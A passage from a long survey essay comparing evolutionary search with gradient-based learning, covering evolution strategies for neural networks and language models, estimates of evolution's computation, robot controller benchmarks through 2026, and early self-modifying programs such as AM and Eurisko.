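Vitaly Feldman's *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (2008) helped to establish exactly which classes qualify. They are the ones a learner could master by proposing answers and being told only how well each one correlates with the ideal, without seeing individual cases. In this theory, evolution is therefore exactly as powerful as learning from overall scores alone.

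Some simple rules are out of reach for blind variation. For example, a lamp could be wired to 100 switches so that it is on only when an odd number of switches in a hidden group are on. Every wrong guess about the group predicts the lamp correctly exactly half the time, even a guess that is off by a single switch. All but one of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible groups therefore get the same score. A program that uses the individual cases can find the group with ordinary algebra from little more than 100 examples. Gradient training usually fails here too, for much the same reason as evolution.

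This is an extreme case, and useful robot behaviour is probably not much like it, because driving or walking slightly better usually raises the score. But the theory shows that mutation and selection fail on some targets because an overall score leaves out information they need, and a faster computer helps little with those targets.

### Robots and games on thousands of processors

By 2017 researchers had enough computing power to try evolution on much larger networks. Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. Their method doesn't keep the best mutant. It makes many random variants of one network, scores them all, and moves the network toward the variants that did well and away from those that did badly. In the simplified version that Qiu and colleagues later used, the update is

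new weights = old weights + (α/*N*) × (*Z*₁ε₁ + … + *Z*ₙεₙ)

The sum runs over all *N* variants. Each ε is one variant's random change to the weights, each *Z* is the number of standard deviations that variant scored above or below the average, and α sets the step size. With three variants at *Z* = 1.2, 0 and −1.2, the weights move toward the first and away from the third, and the second has no effect.

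The random changes are blind, but the method uses their scores to estimate the gradient before taking a step, so it falls between blind and informed variation. It also avoids the logarithmic limit on parallel search, because every variant contributes to the step. The processors hardly need to communicate, since each one only has to send the others a score and can recreate their random changes from shared seeds.

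Salimans and colleagues used evolution to teach a simulated humanoid to walk in about 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores. This took about 11 hours on 18 cores, so the speed-up was nearly proportional to the number of cores. On Atari video games, an hour of training gave results comparable to a day of training with a standard reinforcement learning method. Evolution did better on 23 games and worse on 28, and it needed 3 to 10 times as much game data to match the other method's final performance. The extra data mattered less than it would on a real robot, because game data is easy to generate in simulation and each update took less computation without backpropagation.

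In *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues at Uber used a genetic algorithm that mutated the best networks, without crossover or averaging. Their networks had about four million weights and were competitive with reinforcement learning on several Atari games. A run of a billion frames, equal to more than six months of continuous play at 60 frames per second, took about an hour on 720 cores or four hours on one powerful desktop computer.

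By the rule for a bowl, a network with four million weights would need almost 14 million trials for a single halving, far more than these runs included. So the bowl must be a poor model of the games. On a few of them, generating random networks and keeping the best one beat a well-known reinforcement learning method, which suggests that good solutions are fairly common in those games. The genetic algorithm was much slower than Salimans's method at making the simulated humanoid walk.

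These results show that evolution is not limited to training tiny networks. They are weaker evidence about robots, because they all come from simulators, where failure damages nothing and a thousand trials can run at once.

### Tuning language models with 30 variants

The most surprising counter-evidence comes from language models. Qiu and colleagues took existing models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights and adjusted all the weights with the averaging method, using only 30 variants per update. The 2017 work used 10,000 according to Qiu and colleagues, but at most 1,440 according to *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025). Both figures are far higher than 30, even though the language models were about a thousand times as large as the models in the 2017 work.

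The main test was Countdown, a number puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table compares accuracy on four of the seven models after the same number of training evaluations.

| Model | Before tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
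| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution did better on all seven, even though the researchers tuned the reinforcement learning settings for each model and used the same settings for every evolution run. Evolution usually needed less than a fifth as many evaluations to reach the same accuracy. In a second test, which rewarded short answers, reinforcement learning sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless the researchers added a penalty for differing from the original model. Evolution didn't do this, even without the penalty.

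Countdown is a narrow task with answers that a computer can check, so we can't tell from the scores alone how well the method would work on other tasks. But the method needed remarkably few trials. A later run by members of the same team tuned a 7-billion-weight model with 15,000 variants (500 updates of 30 each), whereas halving the distance to the bottom of a round bowl with that many dimensions would take 24 billion.

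### How billions of weights can act like a few

That run comes from *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), which examines why so few variants are enough. For most of the training, all 30 variants scored worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving. If the computer had kept a variant only when it beat its parent, the search would have stopped.

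The variants were worse because each was a large random step, and any such step damaged the model. The damage was nearly the same for all of them because random steps of this kind have almost exactly equal lengths in a space with billions of dimensions. The differences between their scores therefore still contained information about which directions were better. With these settings, the averaged update was about an eleventh as long as a single variant's step. Damage of this kind grows with the square of the step's length, so the update did about 1/120 as much.

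Averaging works because the useful parts of the random changes add up, while the irrelevant parts partly cancel. The irrelevant part of the update shrinks with the square root of the number of variants, but with 7 billion weights and 30 variants, the model still moved about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one.

Such a step would do great harm if the surface curved equally in every direction, like a round bowl. Dailey and colleagues show that the harm from irrelevant movement depends on the total curvature over all directions. If changing the model in almost any direction makes almost no difference, the total stays small even with many weights, and a large irrelevant movement does little harm.

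One way to count the directions that matter is the effective rank:

(sum of the curvatures)² / (sum of the squared curvatures)

The effective rank is a million if a million weights all have a curvature of 10, but only 20²/200 = 2 if two directions have that curvature and the rest are flat. Shir proves a related result: near the optimum, perfectly flat directions don't affect the progress of the simple search with one parent and one copy. The *n* in the 3.4*n* rule should therefore be the number of directions that curve. A model with 7 billion weights but only 1,000 equally important directions would need about 3,400 trials per halving.

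This also explains why the lower bounds, which apply to problems in which every weight matters, don't rule out the results. Qiu and colleagues had guessed that language models might need adjusting in only a few directions, and the later analysis makes this more plausible.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues instead that searching all the weights directly is ineffective and unstable in practice for models of this size, because random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular to any useful one. With 7 billion weights, a typical random direction is within a thousandth of a degree of a right angle to a useful one. The paper proposes searching a small space built from directions that already reduce the model's error on the task. Qiu and colleagues' results show that "ineffective" is too strong as a general claim. But both explanations require the number of important directions to be small, and the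 *Hyper-ES* method selects them in advance.

Population size can still matter when the score is coarse. If a model's answers are marked only right or wrong, two variants may get exactly the same questions right, and comparing them is then as useless as comparing two variants on a plateau. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that below a certain population size, almost no pair of variants had a usable difference in score, and training stalled.

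Part of that failure came from converting scores to standard deviations. With only two variants, the conversion always gives +1 and −1, whether the scores differ by one question or by a hundred, so a tiny, accidental difference moves the model as far as a large one. Switching off the conversion rescued two-variant runs that had otherwise collapsed.

### What the pretrained start contributes

All these language models had already learned from huge amounts of text through gradients, so tuning them mostly adjusted abilities they already had. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model solved 31% of the puzzles before evolution began, so the search did not start on a plateau, and many small changes could make the model more accurate.

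Training from random weights is a better test of what evolution can do by itself. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model this way, with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. They concluded that this kind of training needs large populations. By contrast, 30 variants were enough to tune a finished model. Their model's prediction error was 3.40 bits per character, slightly lower than the 3.58 of a standard network trained with backpropagation. But the two networks had different designs, and the standard one used plain gradient descent, which isn't the usual method for such networks.

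Sarkar and colleagues could use populations this large because of how they made the random changes. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has almost 17 million weights, and ordinary evolution strategies need a separate random number for each one. The new method takes two lists of 4,096 random numbers and multiplies each number in one by each number in the other, which gives a change for every weight. A variant therefore needs only 8,192 random numbers for that layer. This made training about 100 times as fast for large models.

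Averaging over many variants largely makes up for the directions that each restricted change misses. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that, under a simplified model, the restriction adds only about 0.1% to the random variation in the update at this width. They also tried a version that needs one trial per random direction instead of two. In 14 tests on models of up to 14 billion weights, this version did better than the original in 11 and significantly worse in none.

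More computing power can therefore largely make up for blind variation when trials are fast and can run in parallel, better candidates get better scores, and relatively few directions of variation matter. Starting from a pretrained model helps with the last two conditions. Evolved robot controllers in the 1990s started from random numbers, and their trials were often slow and run one at a time.

### How much computation nature used

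The Sussex group had called natural evolution an existence proof for their approach, "given appropriate resources". People have since tried to put a number on those resources. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* that the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ operations in total. The estimate multiplies two rough numbers:

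- about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, in round figures
- about 10²⁵ operations per second at any one time, on the assumption that there were around 10²¹ animals with very simple nervous systems, like those of tiny worms, each performing about 10⁴ operations per second

A million Nvidia H100 processors, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations per second, would need around three trillion years to do as much.

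Each of these inputs could be wrong by a large factor, and if the number of animals is off by a factor of 100, so is the total. The estimate may also overstate the computation engineers would need, because natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence and most of those worms probably contributed very little to it. But it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings, and it starts with the first neurons, after billions of years of evolution had already produced cells and a genetic code.

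Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) points out that anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, however unlikely that was. If intelligence evolves on only one suitable planet in a million, an engineer repeating Earth's history would need about a million attempts on average, which would increase Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations to 10⁴⁷. According to the wiki article *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, Shulman and Bostrom also concluded that computers would need more than another century of Moore's Law to match the computing power of the whole evolutionary process. Doubling every two years for a century would increase computing power by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

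To judge how lucky Earth was, they looked at the timing of evolution's main steps and at abilities that evolved more than once. Crows, for example, can solve problems and use tools, although their last common ancestor with humans lived over 300 million years ago. Human observers could have existed without clever crows, so the selection effect doesn't explain why crows are clever. Human language and technology have appeared only once, and we can't learn from Earth's history how lucky that was.

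## How evolved controllers compare with learned ones on general tasks

For the Sussex group's prediction to hold, evolved controllers only had to outdo hand-written ones. Researchers didn't have to repeat the whole of natural evolution. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff had made the same prediction a year earlier in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* (1992), and thought hand design was probably already reaching its limits for "real robots doing useful things".

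Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas did a backflip in 2017 and ran a parkour course in 2021. Engineers designed its controllers, which used physical models of the robot to work out what forces would keep it on course.

Much of robotics did later move away from hand-written control, but mainly to learning rather than evolution. The Sussex group was right about some of the details. It preferred neural networks to programs in a high-level language, and it expected robots to need vision before long. Most learned controllers today are neural networks, and those that handle objects usually rely on cameras. But people train them mostly with gradients, not with mutation and selection.

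### Walking, handling objects and following instructions

For walking, the main method is reinforcement learning in simulators that run thousands of robots at once. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on a single graphics processor. The simulated robots all used the same network. They acted for about half a second, the computer adjusted the network based on their rewards, and they continued from where they were. Robots that did well moved to harder terrain, a progression much like the staged tasks in evolutionary robotics.

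The network learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground, including stairs, in about twenty. Domain randomisation helped the network work on the real robot too. The longer run used 4,096 simulated robots and 1,500 updates, which adds up to nearly five weeks of simulated walking.

Handling objects is harder to learn this way. A ribbon is difficult to simulate, and it's not obvious how to score a half-tied bow, so researchers often start from human demonstrations. As Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* explains, a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and the team trains a neural network on the recordings. For each recorded moment, the network receives the camera images and joint positions, and training adjusts it so that its output comes closer to what the person did next. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence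 learned to insert keys and spread peanut butter this way, without force sensors.

To follow instructions, a robot also has to know what the words mean. In July 2023 Google presented RT-2, which it made by taking a model already trained on text and images from the web and training it to control a robot. RT-2 represented each movement as a short string of numbers, so it could produce movements the same way it produced words. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers put a Coke can near photos of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. The robot did, although she had never appeared in the robot training data.

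Models of this type are called vision-language-action models. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* describes a widely used one, π0.5, which takes in text, images and information about the robot and outputs a series of actions. Khepera's 20 numbers did the same basic job, turning eight sensor readings into two motor commands.

### Comparisons on the same robot

The success of learning doesn't prove that it is a better search method than evolution, because far more money and computing power have gone into it. A fairer test would use the same robot, the same task and a similar number of trials. Such tests are rare, but some early ones used Sony's robot dog.

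In *Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2004), Nate Kohl and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin tuned 12 numbers describing the robot dog's gait. They started from a gait set by hand. In each round the computer made 15 variants, raising, lowering or keeping each number at random, and the dogs walked with each variant three times. For each number, the computer compared the average speeds of the variants that had raised it, lowered it or left it alone. It then moved all 12 numbers in the directions that looked better.

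Three robot dogs did about 1,000 walks in three hours. The best gait covered 291 mm per second, or 17.5 metres per minute, compared with 254 mm per second for the fastest hand-tuned gait on the same model. In a companion paper, Kohl and Stone also tried a genetic algorithm on the same 12 numbers, but it did worse than their gradient method.

But Sonia Chernova and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University got a different result that year, in *An Evolutionary Approach to Gait Learning for Four-Legged Robots*. Their evolutionary algorithm matched the best previous learning method and beat their own hand-tuned walks by about 20%. Kohl and Stone had set up the losing genetic algorithm themselves, so its settings may have mattered as much as the type of algorithm.

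Kohl and Stone's method also used only one score per walk and estimated the gradient from random variants. That makes it very similar to the evolution strategies that OpenAI scaled up in 2017, even though its name contains "reinforcement learning". These studies therefore provide little evidence about learning from rewards at every step.

In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht trained simulated robots to hop, run and walk by randomly changing the weights of very simple controllers. Like Kohl and Stone, they used only whole-trial scores. On a standard set of tasks, their method needed about as little data as the best reinforcement learning methods, and at least 15 times less computation than the fastest of them. The comparison may have favored their method, because they tried many settings for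 it and mostly used other groups' published results for the rest. Results also varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random numbers.

However, the controllers were small (the humanoid's had about 6,400 weights), and the robots only had to move forward over flat ground. On Atari games, which need larger networks, evolution strategies had used several times as much data as reinforcement learning.

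Gianpiero Francesca and colleagues tested the Sussex prediction about human designers more directly in *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (2015). They compared automatic methods with human experts on five tasks for a swarm of small wheeled robots. One method evolved neural networks. Another searched for ways to combine ready-made behaviours, such as moving toward a light, with rules for switching between them. On the real robots, the second method did better than the evolved networks but did not beat the experts. It beat them after the team gave it a better search algorithm, though it still used parts that people had written.

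Nobody seems to have run a matched comparison of evolved and learned controllers on a general task. A fair one would be hard to set up, because a robot that learns to clear tables today usually starts from a pretrained model. If evolution started from the same model, the comparison would test only how well evolution tunes it, and if evolution started without the model, the result would mostly reflect the value of pretraining.

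### Where learning gets its advantage

The 1994 corridor experiment shows one source of the difference. In 8,000 trials of 80 steps, the computer calculated 640,000 scores, but selection used only the average for each trial. Consider two imaginary controllers:

| | Score in each of the first 59 steps | Score in each of the last 21 steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives well, then turns into a wall and gets stuck | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
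| Drives slowly throughout | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Evolution treats the two controllers equally, although the first needs only one correction, which reinforcement learning can find. Suppose the algorithm predicted at the bad turn that the robot would earn about 8 more points, but it earned only 0.4. The algorithm uses the difference to make that turn less likely the next time the sensors give similar readings, and it leaves the good driving before the turn mostly unchanged.

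This only helps if some steps have informative rewards. If the robot scores a point only when a dish is in the rack, reinforcement learning has the same bootstrap problem as evolution. Demonstrations avoid this problem because every recorded moment includes an example of what to do. If a person demonstrates a task 300 times for 30 seconds each, and the computer records 20 moments per second, the network gets 180,000 examples before it controls the robot.

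Researchers can also use the same recordings to train more than one controller. A record of what a robot sensed, what it did and what happened next stays accurate when the controller changes, but a trial score describes only the controller that earned it and is of little use once selection has discarded that controller. Some of this experience also transfers between robots. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), Google DeepMind used a dataset with 5,000 hours of object handling to give several kinds of robot a shared sense of touch.

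Researchers could also evolve controllers using recordings, with a fitness function based on training data. But when the examples include correct answers, a computer can calculate the gradient of the error exactly, so mutation offers little advantage.

Pretraining gives a controller knowledge that would take an impractical number of robot trials to learn. A controller starting from random numbers gets only a few bits of information per trial, and from those it would have to learn what a photo is and then which one shows Taylor Swift. Evolution strategies can also tune a pretrained model, as the experiments with language models showed, so this advantage comes from the pretrained starting point, which gradient-based training produced, and not from reinforcement learning.

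Training learned controllers takes a great deal of human work. Rudin and colleagues had to choose and weight the terms of the reward, much as Floreano and Mondada had in 1994, and someone has to steer the robot through each demonstration. The Straits Times' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask* reports that companies are filming people cooking at home and workers in an Indian textile workshop to get more examples. Xinrui Bi of the robot maker AgiBot thinks the supply is still too small for robots to run fully on their own at scale. Learning still depends on the designer's knowledge, though it can also use knowledge that people can show but can't easily write down as a formula.

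### General tasks in late 2026

In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest robot model on 10 November, describing it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. In a pilot at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots using the model took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needed. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026).

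This task is more general than Khepera's corridor task, because loose parts never lie in quite the same way and the order changes from car to car. But it's one job on particular production lines, and the models had a few weeks of extra training first. If the 96% applies to each bracket, a robot that handles 500 in a shift gets 20 wrong. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao of DeepMind expects the last 4% to be difficult. It also reports that Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, says developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in specific situations and a broad range of tasks.

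DeepMind tested breadth in the laboratory on more than 200 tasks, such as serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than with earlier versions, so a task that used to work 40% of the time would now work 52% to 80% of the time.

A better measure of generality is how a robot does on tasks it hasn't practised. The Chinese company X Square Robot tested its model with real robots on 312 tasks, which included handling unfamiliar objects, using tools and coordinating two arms. The model had no demonstrations or extra training for any of them and completed 55.1%, according to Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026). The company still adapted the model to sort parcels for a paying customer.

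General language models can now also control robots. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, could specify exact positions for a robot's gripper, whereas earlier language models had mostly given high-level instructions to another controller. But the model had to pause for seconds between movements.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested nine language models that controlled a simulated humanoid by writing code. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only its notes and code. It then faced ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, including every episode of playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor.

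All nine models walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Grasping was the main weakness. Laurente-Ticong notes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that in every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms. Unlike many evolved walkers, the language models didn't have to keep the robot balanced, because a separate controller did that.

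A model's performance on a robot also depends on the software that connects the two. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by a group called Robocurve in which GPT-6.2 Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, and the median attempt took 16.6 minutes. When Robocurve let the same model adjust the speed of movements and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10, with a median of 4 minutes. A comparison between two robot controllers may therefore partly measure how well each team built the surrounding software.

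Longer jobs are much harder than short ones. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* describes Robots' Last Exam, a test that used 16 complete workflows in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses and other workplaces. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of them with free-floating grippers and a movable camera. None of the nine models completed any when they had to control a simulated robot with a body and two arms. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 separate short tasks (57.5%). At that rate, a job with five such steps would succeed only 6% of the time if failures are independent.

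These results may go out of date quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system gets right in at least four out of five attempts. That share grew from 17% to 25% over a year, then reached 43% three months later. If the pace holds, Playground expects the top system to finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), published shortly before most of that jump, expected robots to take many years, and maybe decades, to match human workers.

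The two forecasts are partly about different things, since a robot could master a benchmark and still be unable to rebuild an engine or learn a new job from a colleague. Average scores can also hide what a system can't do. On the RoboDojo benchmark, GPT-6 Astra briefly ranked first because it excelled at tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, although it struggled with precise movements. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* notes that a couple more precision tasks might have changed the ranking. It also describes a Fauna Robotics robot that walked well on almost every surface but failed on one high-friction carpet, a problem similar to one Sony's engineers had faced.

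Robots with learned controllers already do a wide range of tasks in places they weren't trained in, though they are not yet as general as a human worker. Evolved controllers have no comparable record.

### What evolution is still good for

Building useful robots was never some researchers' main reason for using evolution. In 1993, Cliff and colleagues hoped their technique would also help explain how animals are "built". Robots that go through mutation and selection are useful to biologists because an experimenter can set conditions that would be impossible to control in animals and repeat the whole evolutionary history many times.

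Markus Waibel, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller used this in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011). Hamilton's rule, from 1964, predicts that selection favours helping another individual when

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the one it helps, and *r* is how closely related the two are. If helping costs 2 units of fitness and gives 8, it should spread when *r* is above 0.25, which is the relatedness of half-siblings. Biologists had found it hard to test the numbers because they could rarely measure the costs and benefits in real animals.

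Waibel and colleagues simulated groups of small robots that collected food. A robot could keep the credit for an item or share it with the rest of its group. They set how much fitness a robot lost by sharing, how much the others gained, and how related the robots were, then evolved the robots' neural networks for hundreds of generations. In every case, Hamilton's rule correctly predicted how related the robots had to be for sharing to evolve.

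The rule held in these networks even though genes interacted and single mutations could change behaviour drastically. The simplest derivations of the rule assume that genes have small effects that add up, so the experiment is good evidence that the rule is robust. This weakens the objection that the rule follows mathematically from certain assumptions and that a simulation will obey it if the programmer builds in the same ones. The experiment doesn't show what the costs and benefits are for any real animal.

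In an earlier experiment with Sara Mitri and Stéphane Magnenat, Floreano and Keller gave foraging robots a light that other robots could see. Groups of related robots evolved to use the light to help each other find food. When the robots were unrelated and selection favoured individuals, they evolved to light up away from the food, which drew competitors away from it. These misleading signals came from selection between individuals, so a method that optimised one controller for the group's success would not have produced them.

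Evolution is also useful for engineering problems that have no gradient to follow. A robot can have four legs or five but not 4.01, so a computer can't calculate how a slightly larger number of legs would affect its speed. Evolution can still search such designs because mutation and selection need only a score for each one. Josh Bongard, in *Evolutionary robotics*, argued that this changes the aim of the work from improving the behaviour of one hand-designed robot to building a system that keeps designing and manufacturing different ones. Meixner, Hazard and Pollard, in *Automated Design of Simple and Robust Manipulators for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Tasks*, used evolution strategies to design simple robot hands for turning and moving objects within the grasp. The hands became far more robust when the search took uncertainty into account. Evolution isn't the only method for such problems,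 though, and the search for the metamachines' bodies used Bayesian optimisation.

Evolution can also supply many different solutions where ordinary training supplies one, as it did for the six-legged robot that recovered from damage. Gradients can help find these solutions, so the approach doesn't depend on blind variation. In *Policy Gradient Assisted MAP-Elites* (2021), Olle Nilsson and Antoine Cully filled the same kind of grid with controllers, producing half of the new ones by crossover and mutation and half with gradients from reinforcement learning. The gradients made it practical to fill the grid with larger neural networks.

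Evolution also suits swarms because it can put a copy of the same network in every robot and score the group as a whole. When ten boats patrol an area, for example, it's hard to tell which boat's turn at which moment improved the group's score. Reinforcement learning has to work out each boat's share of the credit, so it loses some of the advantage it gets from rewarding individual steps.

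## Programs that change programs: from random edits to language models

Most evolved controllers consist largely of numbers, and a small change to a number usually changes a robot's behaviour only a little. A small change to the text of an ordinary program is much more likely to break it, as Holland acknowledged. How well a computer can improve programs, perhaps including its own, therefore depends a lot on where the proposed changes come from.

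### Friedberg's random instructions

In the summer of 1957 Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, tried making random changes to programs on an IBM 704 computer. According to The Harvard Crimson, he thought that people who wanted machines to translate, or to solve mathematical problems with imagination, could either turn these activities into an exact science or build machines that didn't need precise instructions.

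Friedberg simulated a very simple computer whose programs had 64 instructions. A typical task was to check whether two stored bits were both 1 and put the answer in a particular place. The learning program began with random instructions, ran them and checked the answer. Each success made that program's instructions more likely to appear in the same positions in later programs.

*Some experiments in machine learning* (1959) reports that the method failed several hundred thousand times before its first success, on one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could think of. A task made of two such tasks would take several hundred thousand times as long, or perhaps a million hours of computing, because the chances of success on the two parts multiply. The same happens when several weights all have to be right before a controller scores anything.

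Friedberg's program changed one instruction at a time, so it kept testing programs almost identical to ones that had just failed. Choosing all 64 instructions afresh each time would have been about 1,000 times faster. The program's tallies were also of little use, because they credited each instruction separately when success depended on groups of instructions working together. For example, an instruction that copies a result to the right place is useless unless an earlier instruction has calculated the result.

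In a follow-up, *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) compared versions with and without this scoring of instructions and concluded that scoring could help. But even the improved machine did slightly worse than chance. Many of the improvements made the search more random, which alone would bring the results closer to chance. Splitting a problem into parts and solving them one after another worked much better, and this didn't depend on scoring the instructions.

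### AM: edits that suited mathematics

In the mid-1970s, Douglas Lenat at Stanford University tried guiding the changes with heuristics, or rules of thumb. His program AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics. One heuristic was to make a more general version of any concept that had few examples.

AM made new concepts by editing short Lisp programs. For example, its definition of a "set of sets" was a program of about two lines that checked that something was a set and that each of its elements was also a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gave a working definition of a list of lists. AM then searched for examples of the new concept and for patterns in them.

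This took AM surprisingly far. It reached the natural numbers, addition, multiplication and prime numbers, and proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians already knew all of this, but nobody had put it into the program. After about 200 discoveries, AM began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the share of AM's concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

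Lenat blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets and not for numbers. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) rebuilt part of the program and found another cause. AM had reached numbers through a heuristic that replaced every element of a list with the symbol T, so every list of five things became the same list of five Ts. Lenat himself recognised these lists as numbers and named them. The heuristic could detect only a few built-in ways of grouping lists and could do nothing further with the lists of Ts, so AM used it only once. Haase argued that a discovery program will stall unless it can use its own discoveries to make further ones.

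### What Eurisko could rewrite

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could apply its heuristics to other heuristics as well as to concepts. It stored each heuristic as a form with named slots for information such as when to use it and what actions to take. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program could change four kinds of things, with very different results.

| What Eurisko changed | Result |
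|---|---|
| Concepts and heuristics for a subject | many useless, some valuable |
| The kinds of slot available | about one new kind for every seven new heuristics |
| Short pieces of its own Lisp code | mostly useless changes or bugs, with occasional improvements |
| The code that controlled what it did next | always bugs |

Lenat had made the control code editable so that Eurisko could improve it. He attributed the failures partly to Eurisko's limited knowledge of programming. A large program has thousands of parts that depend on one another, and he compared random changes to such a program with mutations in a living thing.

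Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a wargame in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Each ship had about 50 settings, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game and gave Eurisko a reasonable starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko changed the fleet, simulated battles between old and new versions, and looked for rules that explained why the winner had won. The first changes were random, but later ones followed these rules.

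After about 10,000 battles and 1,300 hours of computing, Eurisko had a fleet of 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. The fleet won the American championship in 1981, although Lenat had never played the game. In a typical battle it lost 50 ships while sinking all 20 of the enemy's. The organisers then changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with fast ships that had no armour. Johnson reports that the organisers asked Lenat not to come back after that. Eurisko could adapt partly because some of its heuristics were quite general, such as choosing nearly extreme settings.

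Each morning Lenat read what Eurisko had done overnight, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and thought neither would have won alone. Most of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, such as from 370 people to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Exploiting such rules was fair in a game but would be no use to a navy.

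Eurisko relied on more than random mutation to win the tournament, and another experiment by Lenat shows how much guidance from heuristics could matter. He simulated animals that competed and had mutated offspring. They made almost no progress when the mutations were random. Progress became rapid after Eurisko identified which changes tended to appear together in successful animals and made heuristics that combined them, so one offspring could get thicker fur, more fat and smaller ears at once. Lenat gives no figures for the difference, and the result depends on the simulation having such regularities to find.

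### Lenat and Brown's diagnosis

By 1984 Lenat had a different explanation of AM's success, which he and John Seely Brown set out in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They argued that AM was exploring short Lisp programs, although it had seemed to be exploring mathematics. Lisp has its roots in mathematics, so many useful mathematical ideas take only a line or two to write in it. A small change to one of these programs therefore often produced another meaningful idea. Much of this argument also appears in Lenat's 1983 paper.

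AM's edits stopped working well as its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Heuristics had this problem from the start, because Lenat first wrote each one as two blocks of code, one for its conditions and one for its actions, and some blocks were more than a page long. Editing them almost always produced rules that were useless or worse. Over six years he split the blocks into many specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. The same editing operations then began to produce good heuristics.

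So Lenat had improved the results by changing the encoding, while the kinds of edit stayed much the same. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, this led Lenat and Brown to ask where the meaning of such a program's discoveries comes from. Much of it had come from the people who designed the language.

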